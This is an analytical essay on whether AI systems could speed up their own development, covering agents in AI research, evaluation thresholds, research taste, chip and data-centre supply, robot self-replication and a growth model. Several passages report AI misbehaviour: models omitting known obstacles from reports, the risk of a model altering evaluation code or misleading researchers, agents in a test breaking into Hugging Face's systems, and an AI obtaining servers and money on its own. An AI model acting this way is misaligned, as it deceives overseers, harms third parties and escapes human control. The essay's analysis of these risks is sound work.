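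The share of code that an AI writes can be much larger than its share of the work. An engineer might spend a morning figuring out what a change should do, have Claude write 500 lines in a few minutes, and spend the afternoon checking them. Nearly all of the time would have gone into the engineer's work, even though Claude wrote all of the code.

On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76 per cent in May 2026. Another Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections. Some of the work Claude does would probably not have been done otherwise. In April, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have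 needed four years to do the same work.

There is less agreement about whether other engineers can easily understand and build on the code. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than theirs in late 2025 and is now about equal. People still review it, and Anthropic says review has become a bottleneck because there is now so much more code.

Anthropic's training-code task tests coding and experimenting together. Claude is given a fixed goal, to make a training program faster, and it rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. Its average speed-up rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in under a year. This is strong evidence that Claude can carry out a well-defined experiment better than most people can, but the task doesn't test whether Claude would have thought of running one.

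### Runs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which follows an earlier publication of the same name and has data to October, reports that agents with no human help succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent in launching them. Monitoring mostly means noticing when a number is wrong, while launching a run requires getting many settings right at once, and a mistake may not show for hours.

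Agents are also good at finding out why something broke. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some pasted text. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

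Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Agents may have caused much of the increase, but OpenAI also had far more compute than before. The eWeek article *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this makes it hard to tell how much agents contributed.

OpenAI's research organisation reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

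Spending has a similar weakness as a measure, although it shows how much researchers want the tools. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, guesses that staff had by then gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October the median had reached $2,400.

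### Results, and what goes into the next model

Whoever interprets an experiment needs to know what went wrong in it. For example, an agent might report that training on failures added 3 points but omit that a third of the test runs crashed. The gain may exist only because the crashes removed the hardest problems. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

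OpenAI also describes a more serious version of the problem, in which a model could alter evaluation code, generate unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and pass automated checks and human review, and the damage would appear only in later models.

People make the final decision about what to scale up, and a simple test probably couldn't replace their judgment. Suppose ten changes have each helped in small experiments. The changes can interfere with one another, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. No company can afford to train a full-size model for each, so people have to predict from small runs what will happen in a large one. Small runs can mislead, as in Anthropic's supervision study, where a method that closed nearly the whole gap in the experiment worked less well on production models.

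People also decide when to stop training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models they planned to release, after agents in a test had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### The automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that would also set its own research questions and need less supervision.

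Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But agents still need a lot of steering. Over about six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded involved at least one human intervention.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's own later estimates show substantial improvement, though they may not cover the same tasks. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate with no human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

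In the October figures, agents still fail or need help on about two in three of the longer tasks. The chances multiply, as with the kitchen robot's fridge task, so an agent would complete four such tasks in a row without help in only about 1.5 per cent of attempts. Real agents can retry, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but it shows why one correction from a person at the right moment helps so much. The phrase "under human direction" is therefore an essential part of OpenAI's definition.

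The published rates in OpenAI's September report are also biased, because they cover only work where success is fairly easy to recognise. An automated classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Anthropic has tried to measure its agents' share of its AI research and development. According to its R&D Automation Index, Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading", a level Anthropic labels AL4, means that Claude drives a piece of work forward while people supervise.

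Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, as it acknowledged. If those models overrate AI-written work, as the AI reviewers that Iacob and colleagues tested did, they would inflate the index. A constant bias alone could not easily produce a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact level. It would also help to know which work makes up the 26 per cent, because leading the debugging of failed runs would free up a lot of people's time, but choosing what to train next matters more to the successor.

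### OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The higher threshold, Critical, concerns fully automated AI research. A model could therefore reach High by being useful enough to researchers, without ever choosing a research question.

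In July 2026, none of the models covered by OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from it, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at High and GPT-6.2 Sol below it, which makes Astra the first model at that level that the company has released to outside users. OpenAI used five tests:

- In Internal Research Debugging, the model receives code and logs from OpenAI experiments that failed and has to identify the cause.
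- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip. The program must run faster than a reference version and produce the same output.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a given accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already-trained model at a specified task, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
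- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a competition. OpenAI scores the predictions on examples held back from training and ranks them against reference solutions.

OpenAI calls the first two evaluations Initial Stage and the other three Secondary Stage. The Secondary Stage evaluations come closer to producing a successor because the model has to train another model, not just repair or speed up part of the process.

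Mowshowitz sees the huge jump in the NanoGPT score as a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task. He would have liked more curiosity about the scores that went down. He thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff have seen in daily use.

That seems about right, but in each of these tests a person has already picked the problem, and the model's solution can be checked by a computer or against an answer key. The tests therefore cover the middle of the research process well, but hardly cover choosing a problem or judging a result that can't be checked this way. The two models may also not differ sharply. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, Mowshowitz found only a very small gap between Astra and Sol, though several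 other tests separated them clearly.

### Why agents succeed at some research and fail at other research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents whose goal was to produce a piece of research rather than achieve a score. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

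A month later, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making models behave as their developers intend, had succeeded on ten well-specified failures. With a well-specified failure, the agents start with a description of what has gone wrong and can test whether a fix removes it. An agent writing a paper can check that its code runs and that its tables match its data, but no program can check whether the experiment answers the question or whether the result matters.

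An agent can achieve more with a good test, even if its ideas are no better. Suppose each idea has a 5 per cent chance of working. If the agent can use a test to tell which ideas work, it can try 50 and has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or roughly 92 per cent, chance of finding one that does. Without a test, it must pick one of the 50, and it will be right 5 per cent of the time unless its judgement is better than chance. Models have also had much more practice at tasks with tests, because those are the ones that reinforcement learning can use.

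Ease of checking explains most of the contrast, including the agents' near-perfect score in the April study of weak supervisors, where every attempt returned a number, but it doesn't explain all of it. The lowest rate in OpenAI's breakdown was 25 per cent, for writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though such code is fairly easy to test for speed and correct output, much easier than a research paper. Perhaps the code depends on many undocumented details of OpenAI's systems, or perhaps the tasks were just harder.

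The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is also thin, with two papers and one repeat. Researchers who have written a paper are good judges of other work on its question because they know the subject better than almost anyone, but they have also spent months on their own answer and may judge a different one harshly. A larger study could mix the agents' papers with papers by people who had the same question and the same amount of time, without telling the judges which were which.

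### Research taste

*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), a Der Spiegel report on self-improving AI, includes an objection from Zitong Yang, who had just defended a doctorate on the subject at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI. Yang argues that a system that truly taught itself would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would work out all the smaller tasks. Present models can't do this, so people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve. People also have to check the output, because models too often invent something that doesn't work. If a system can't tell whether its output is any good, Yang says, its self-improvement loop may stop after the first round.

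Both points fit the evidence from inside the companies, where planning is a tiny part of what agents do and human review is delaying the code. The objection is weaker against agents that work within a problem someone has given them. In Anthropic's April study, people chose the problem, but the agents broke it down into experiments and decided what to try next. Jeff Clune, a co-founder of the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. His company depends on that being true, and the results so far don't show that a solution exists for choosing problems.

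Anthropic uses "research taste" for the skills people still have over AI, including choosing the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. It gives two replies to the objection that these skills matter most in research. First, AI rarely advances through great insights. Ideas like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. So even if Claude never acquired good taste, people who only set directions could steer much more work. Second, taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

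The argument from incremental progress is persuasive for engineering but less so for experiments, which require compute even when they take little human time. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. When ideas and code are plentiful but compute is scarce, choosing the right experiments becomes more valuable.

Suppose a team has 20 ideas, 4 of which would help, and enough compute to try 5. If it chooses at random, it will find one good idea on average. A researcher whose five picks include three good ideas does as well as random choice would in 15 trials on average, so in this case taste in choosing ideas has the same effect as tripling the compute for experiments.

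The example also suggests a way to measure taste separately from coding skill. Researchers and models would each pick five ideas from the same list of 20, then the team would test the whole list and count how many good ideas each had picked. Testing 20 ideas takes four times as much compute as testing five, so in practice the trials would have to use small models, and ideas that help a small model may not help a large one.

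Anthropic has tried a test that takes fewer resources. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. It preferred the model's step 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

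With 129 moments, that 13-point rise is only about twice its standard error, if the two results are independent. More importantly, Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If one choice in five were poor, a model as good as Mythos Preview would win about 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 20, or 29 per cent, of all comparisons. So the model would be a useful second opinion for a researcher who suspects that something has gone wrong, but letting it make every decision would worsen the research.

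Another weakness of the test is that nobody ran the model's suggestion, so only the result of what the researcher did is known. The judge had to predict how the suggestion would have turned out, and a suggestion can sound sensible and still fail.

Teaching a model research taste runs into similar problems. The simplest method is to train it to predict which experiments good researchers choose, but then it learns their blind spots too. Rewarding the model for how a whole project turns out avoids this, but the feedback is slow. Ten teams that each finish a project every three months produce 40 results a year, many of them affected by luck, while a model can get millions of scores from programming exercises in the same time.

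Predicting the results of experiments gives faster feedback. The model writes down what it expects before each run, and training corrects it afterwards, as it would a forecaster. A company that runs thousands of experiments has plenty of data for this. But a model that predicts results well may still choose experiments badly. An experiment whose result everyone can foresee wastes computing power, and a reward for surprising results would favour experiments that are unpredictable because they are badly designed or mostly noise. The reward would have to measure how much a result changes what the team does next, and whether that change later proves right.

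Recorded research sessions could also become training material if someone tested the alternatives. An agent could restart a session at the point where the researcher took a detour, follow its own suggestion to the end, and compare the two outcomes. This would replace a judge's guess about which choice was better with an actual result. It is practical for a debugging session of a few hours, but impractical for a decision about what a research group should work on for the next year.

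## How it would get chips, power and machines

Even an AI system with good research ideas needs chips to test them and a data centre to train its successor. Developers can use their existing chips more efficiently, buy or rent more, design better ones, or automate the factories that make chips and robots. A faster training program can help within weeks, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

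### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better training recipe doubles it, a company can train an equally capable model on half its chips, or use all of them to train a model that would previously have needed twice as many. Genewein and colleagues therefore multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for the computing that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and at least 3 for algorithms. The product is about 11, and the factor of 3 from algorithms is almost as large as the 3.75 from the other two combined.

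The third number is the least certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a 95 per cent range from about 1.8-fold to just over sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to predict text as well as the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks at the models with the best algorithms of their time, puts the gain at around ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold.

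These studies measure different things. Predicting text is a narrower test than a collection of benchmarks, and it misses any improvement from later training. The benchmark method has to estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute, and the estimate depends heavily on how much one thinks compute improves performance.

For example, suppose the best models gain 15 points in a year while their training compute triples. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the tripling accounts for 9.5 of the 15, and the other 5.5 equal a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. If a tenfold increase adds only 10 points, the tripling accounts for 4.8, and the other 10.2 equal a more than tenfold gain in efficiency.

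Efficiency gains also depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a range of innovations at a small scale and found that together they improved efficiency about eightfold, whereas an earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. Much of the gap comes from innovations that save more compute as models grow. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from an older design to the Transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the rest.

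Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of the improvement to many small changes that add up. The difference matters for self-improvement, because agents already find small changes and have yet to show that they can find another Transformer. If the best ideas pay off only at large scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips would also get less from them. (Whether research itself would stall without more chips for experiments is a separate question.)

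AI has already made some existing hardware more productive. Google's AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. That is a lot of machines, but better scheduling can only recover capacity that was being wasted.

Making AI systems cheaper to run also helps, because a company can then run more research agents on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

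Better algorithms have not reduced the demand for hardware so far. Companies have used them to train more capable models, and have bought more chips as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

### From revenue to data centres

Customers pay a developer to use its model, the developer pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company builds another data centre, where the developer trains the next model. People sign the contracts, but revenue from the model's work helps pay for them.

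Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

Much of this money comes from advertising, online shopping and older software rather than from AI. The four companies are also now investing nearly all the cash their operations bring in. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial report, puts their investments in the first nine months of 2026 at 496.7 billion dollars and their cash from all operations at 498 billion. (Fitzgerald's total for the same months, which also includes equipment acquired through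 finance leases, is over 515 billion.) To keep growing on that scale, the companies will need higher revenue or money from investors and lenders.

Some lenders are already nervous. The yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, approached 15 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch infers many of these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the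 true value.

Construction takes a year or more even when money is available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from breaking ground to one gigawatt of total power, based partly on the builders' own projections. Epoch AI allows about 150 days after the roof is on to fit out the building, install the racks and connect the network. Companies now place large orders years ahead. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Invests $1.5B In SB Energy For OpenAI Data Center* describes a campus in Ohio whose first 4.25 gigawatts are due to come online between 2028 and 2030.

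Companies can spend less than planned even when they have the money. Microsoft invested 45.2 billion dollars in the third quarter instead of the 50 billion it had forecast. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports that this was because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

### What one gigawatt costs

The research firm Bernstein estimated in October 2026 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs between 34.6 and 39.5 billion dollars, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). The top figure is for a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and one can roughly reconstruct it. In an earlier Bernstein breakdown, reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, each rack of 72 chips draws 220 kilowatts, and the racks use 78 per cent of the site's power. That gives

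1,000,000 kW × 0.78 ÷ 220 kW ≈ 3,550 racks.

The racks cost about 26.7 billion dollars at Bernstein's October price of 7.52 million dollars each. The other 12.8 billion pays for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had revenue of 46 billion dollars in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is 15.3 billion a month, so the gigawatt site would cost about 2.6 months of AWS's revenue. A model developer with revenue of, say, 5 billion dollars a month would need about eight months' revenue. Both companies also have running costs, so saving up for the site out of profit would take much longer.

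Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a higher price of 50 billion dollars per gigawatt, or 3.3 months of AWS's revenue. Prices differ partly because people count gigawatts differently. Bernstein counts the power of the whole site, while Epoch often counts only the computing equipment, so the whole site uses more power than Epoch's figure. Epoch AI (2026) expects xAI's Colossus 2 to cost 58 billion dollars for 1.53 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 38 billion per gigawatt.

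Most developers rent their computing equipment, which spreads the cost. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of this equipment costs 8.5 billion dollars a year, or 13 billion if the chips last only three years. The lower figure is about 14 per cent of the hypothetical developer's revenue, before adding any profit for the equipment's owner.

Huang, who sells the equipment, says that such a site can earn about 40 billion dollars a year. If that were typical, one data centre would quickly pay for the next. But revenue on that scale depends on customers wanting that much more AI at today's prices, and it also has to cover staff, research and training new models.

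### AI in chip design

Chip designers first decide what the circuits must compute, then where to place them. AI has contributed to both stages. AlphaEvolve proposed a way to simplify a matrix-multiplication circuit, and Google's engineers accepted it for a future TPU, the company's own AI chip. AlphaChip, which arranges circuits on a chip, is better known and more disputed.

AlphaChip places the large blocks on a chip, such as memories, one at a time. A conventional program then positions the smaller parts, and a formula scores the layout, penalising long wires, crowded parts and congested wiring. Reinforcement learning trains AlphaChip on those scores. Its developers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts as good as or better than human ones in under six hours.

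In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that they could not confirm the claimed advantage. Kahng had written the commentary that *Nature* published alongside the original paper, and he later retracted the commentary. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for the developers in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), objecting that the critics had not let the system practise on other chips first, had collected training experience with 26 processes instead of 512, had stopped training too early, and had tested it on older kinds of chip. Skipping the practice matters because, on one processor, the system needed 48 hours without it to approach what it achieved in six hours with it.

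The critics then ran new tests, which they describe in an updated version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used Google's own pretrained weights, ten times as many processes as before, twice the recommended number of training rounds, and designs for modern chips. Human experts still did better than Google's method, and so did simulated annealing, which also used far less computing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

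Goldie and colleagues offer other evidence. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the paper. In a blind test inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. The programs' licences forbid public comparisons, so nobody outside Google can check these results. *Communications of the ACM* quotes one critic, Madden, who asks why Google doesn't run the public benchmarks itself.

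The published tests favour the critics on whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. Google's repeated use of it shows that its layouts are good enough for a very expensive product, but not that they are the best available. The dispute matters less for self-improvement than its bitterness suggests. Simulated annealing is also a program, so computers can do much of this job whichever side is right. A better layout also shortens wires and saves power, but it doesn't make a chip many times faster.

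Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a different company from Recursive Superintelligence. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) says it wants AI to design chips for training better AI, which would then design better chips. Engineers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each separately, but Ricursive optimises the whole chip at once, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Goldie talks about designing a chip in a week instead of six months to two years, which would make it worthwhile to design chips for much smaller markets.

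CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out that Ricursive had no commercial chip when investors valued it at four billion dollars in January 2026. The company's idea is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is mostly the founders' earlier work, including AlphaChip.

### Why a finished design has to wait

A finished chip design is a set of files. A factory must turn the files into masks, which act as stencils for light, and then build the circuits on silicon wafers in many hundreds of steps, which takes months. Engineers test the first chips, correct any faults and sometimes start again. The factory then has to make the chips in quantity and combine them with memory.

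Suppose design takes twelve months, the first batch four, testing and corrections four, and volume production another four. Cutting design to one week would make that stage about fifty times faster, but would only halve the total, from 24 months to a little over 12. Better simulation could save more time by catching faults before the first batch, and AI could probably help with that. In one real case, the AlphaChip layouts for Google's Trillium chip went to the factory in October 2022, and Google announced the chip 19 months later, in May 2024.

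Three supplies are especially hard to increase quickly:

- **Lithography machines** project the circuit patterns onto wafers. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It ships a few dozen a year. Each has many thousands of parts, and some of these, such as the mirrors, come from a single specialist supplier.
- **Memory** has to feed the chips with data fast enough to keep them busy. 卜 reports that prices for one kind of storage memory rose 11.3-fold between April 2023 and May 2026. Bernstein also warned that a shortage of another kind, used alongside the main processors, could limit expansion.
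- **Power connections** depend on grid operators, permits, transformers and new power stations. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than 500 million dollars over its life. The analysis finds that getting connected quickly matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks.

AI can help supply chips, power and machines, for example by finding faults in a production line or planning a power grid. But if a factory that makes lithography mirrors needs more polishing machines, they have to be physically built, which takes time. If AI software suddenly improved, it would therefore run for a long time on hardware that people had ordered before the improvement.

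### Machines that build machines

The last route would remove some of these delays by having machines build the factories, the tools inside them and eventually more of themselves. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without needing an endless series of nested descriptions of itself.

Besides its tape of instructions, the machine has a body with three parts:

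1. A constructor reads the tape and builds the body that it describes.
2. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the other two in order, puts the new tape into the new body and switches it on.

The tape only has to describe the machine's body, because the machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

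Von Neumann's machine picked its parts from a ready supply around it. A real factory has to make or buy its motors, bearings and chips, and engineers call the share of its own parts that a factory system can make "closure". The RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath, was far from full closure. It first copied its own printed plastic parts in 2008, but people had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the machine.

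Closure of 96 per cent sounds almost complete, but the last few per cent can control the speed of growth. If a system makes a share *c* of its machines by weight, and outsiders supply *M* tonnes of the remaining parts a year, it can add at most

*M* ÷ (1 − *c*)

tonnes of machines a year. With 40 tonnes of outside parts and 96 per cent closure, the limit is 1,000 tonnes a year, however many robots there are. The system then grows by the same amount every year instead of doubling. Weight can also be a misleading measure. Chips make up a tiny part of a robot's weight, but making them takes the longest and most specialised supply chain of any of its parts.

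A NASA study in 1980 sketched a factory on the Moon that would start with 100 tonnes of equipment and use lunar soil and sunlight to make a copy of itself in about a year. The factory would still have needed electronics from Earth at first, and nobody has built anything close to it.

### How far robots build robots, and how fast they could multiply

Robots have helped build robots for decades. The Japanese company Fanuc uses its own robot arms to make more of them, and parts of its factories can reportedly run for weeks with nobody present. In 2025, the American companies Figure and Apptronik announced plans for their humanoid robots to help assemble other humanoids.

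These factories automate the assembly and machining of a product that people designed, using parts from hundreds of suppliers. People also install and repair the production line. Repairs are harder to automate than welding because each one happens in a slightly different place and may take dozens of steps. The kitchen robot's failure to put the mustard in the fridge partly illustrates this difficulty.

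If robots could do all the physical work, the speed of growth would depend on how quickly machines could build new machines worth as much as themselves. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $80 worth of new machines a year, while $10 worth wears out. The stock grows at a rate of 70 per cent a year, and with continuous reinvestment it doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.7, or about one year. If half the output goes to customers instead, net growth falls to 30 per cent and doubling takes 2.3 years.

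Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, made a rough estimate in 2025 that also came to about a year. They assumed that AI did all the thinking and robots all the manual work, with physical technology otherwise much as it is now. They expected later doublings to be faster as the technology improved.

Wartime industry offers a rough precedent for the forecast of yearly doubling. American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output roughly every 17 months. But this growth came partly from converting car factories and hiring millions of people, while the tools, mines and power stations that supported the factories grew much more slowly. Yearly doubling would require all of these inputs to grow as fast, or new designs that avoid the inputs that can't. If the number of advanced lithography machines took three years to double, robots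 could multiply for a while using simpler chips, but the computing power for a better AI would grow more slowly.

The estimate also describes how fast a fully automated industry might grow once it exists. It gives very little indication of how long the hardest part, building the first one, would take.

### Hardware on its own account

In these cases, a company or government owns the machines. An AI system could also try to get computing power for itself by earning money and renting servers. Skill alone may not be enough, because businesses expect a person or organisation to be behind every account.

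The law treats an AI system as property, so it can't own a server or sign a contract in its own name. A company can do both, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might let someone set up a company, put software in charge and then leave. Nobody knows whether courts would accept that arrangement. A willing human owner could hold the server and sign contracts instead, but could then be sued, taxed or ordered to switch the system off.

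An AI system would also need a way to pay. Banks must check who their customers are, but a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, which a program can hold. The money still has to come from somebody, and earning it isn't easy. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office in 2025, the model gave too many discounts, sold some goods below cost and lost money. Later versions did better, but people still did the physical work and owned the business.

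A cloud company may rent out one small server after little more than checking a payment card. Someone who wants thousands of advanced chips has to negotiate a contract, show that they can pay, and often satisfy export rules, so people have many chances to ask who is buying.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has found that models are getting better at simplified versions of the tasks required for autonomous replication. It has not shown that they could replicate reliably in the real world.

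The amount of computing matters as much as access to it. Suppose an AI system makes a profit of $100,000 a month and spends all of it on computing. At Epoch's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, it could afford about 0.14 megawatts. With the equipment planned for Colossus 2, that would power the equivalent of about 170 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that people often use as a unit of computing power. Colossus 2 should have the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s.

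With 170 chips, a system could run copies of a model and do small experiments, which could be a serious problem if nobody had authorised it, but it could not train a leading successor. To compete with the companies, it would need roughly ten thousand times the income, and suppliers willing to sell data centres to a customer they couldn't identify. A much easier way for an AI system to get hardware on that scale is to be useful enough that its owner buys more.

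## When improvement speeds itself up and when it stalls

Without new researchers or chips, a company's AI progress speeds up only if its models get better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Economists can state this condition precisely, but nobody has measured either rate well.

### A model of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which researchers improve a technology and its current level affects how hard it is to improve further. In their version the technology is algorithmic efficiency, *A*. With AI, the level of efficiency also affects progress in a second way, because higher efficiency raises the capability of the models, *C*, and more capable models do more of the research that raises *A*.

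The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. The basic model has three:

- *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on its own improvement, with the same researchers and models. If *a* is 1, the same team finds the same percentage gain every year. If it is below 1, the percentage gains shrink as ideas get harder to find.
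- *b* is the effect of capability on the pace of research.
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability.

The second route passes through two links, so their elasticities multiply. With people and chips held fixed, progress accelerates if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* on its own is well below 1, which is why those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing steadily. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. If models then become twice as useful in research, so that *b* is 1, the total rises to 1.2 and progress speeds up.

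The yearly growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power of (total − 1). If the total is 0.8, a tenfold rise in *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 10⁻⁰·², or 0.63. The table shows the results for a company whose efficiency is initially tripling each year, assuming the total stays constant.

| Total | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in *A* | Years for the first tenfold rise | Years for the second | Years for the third |
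|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times the original | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the original | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

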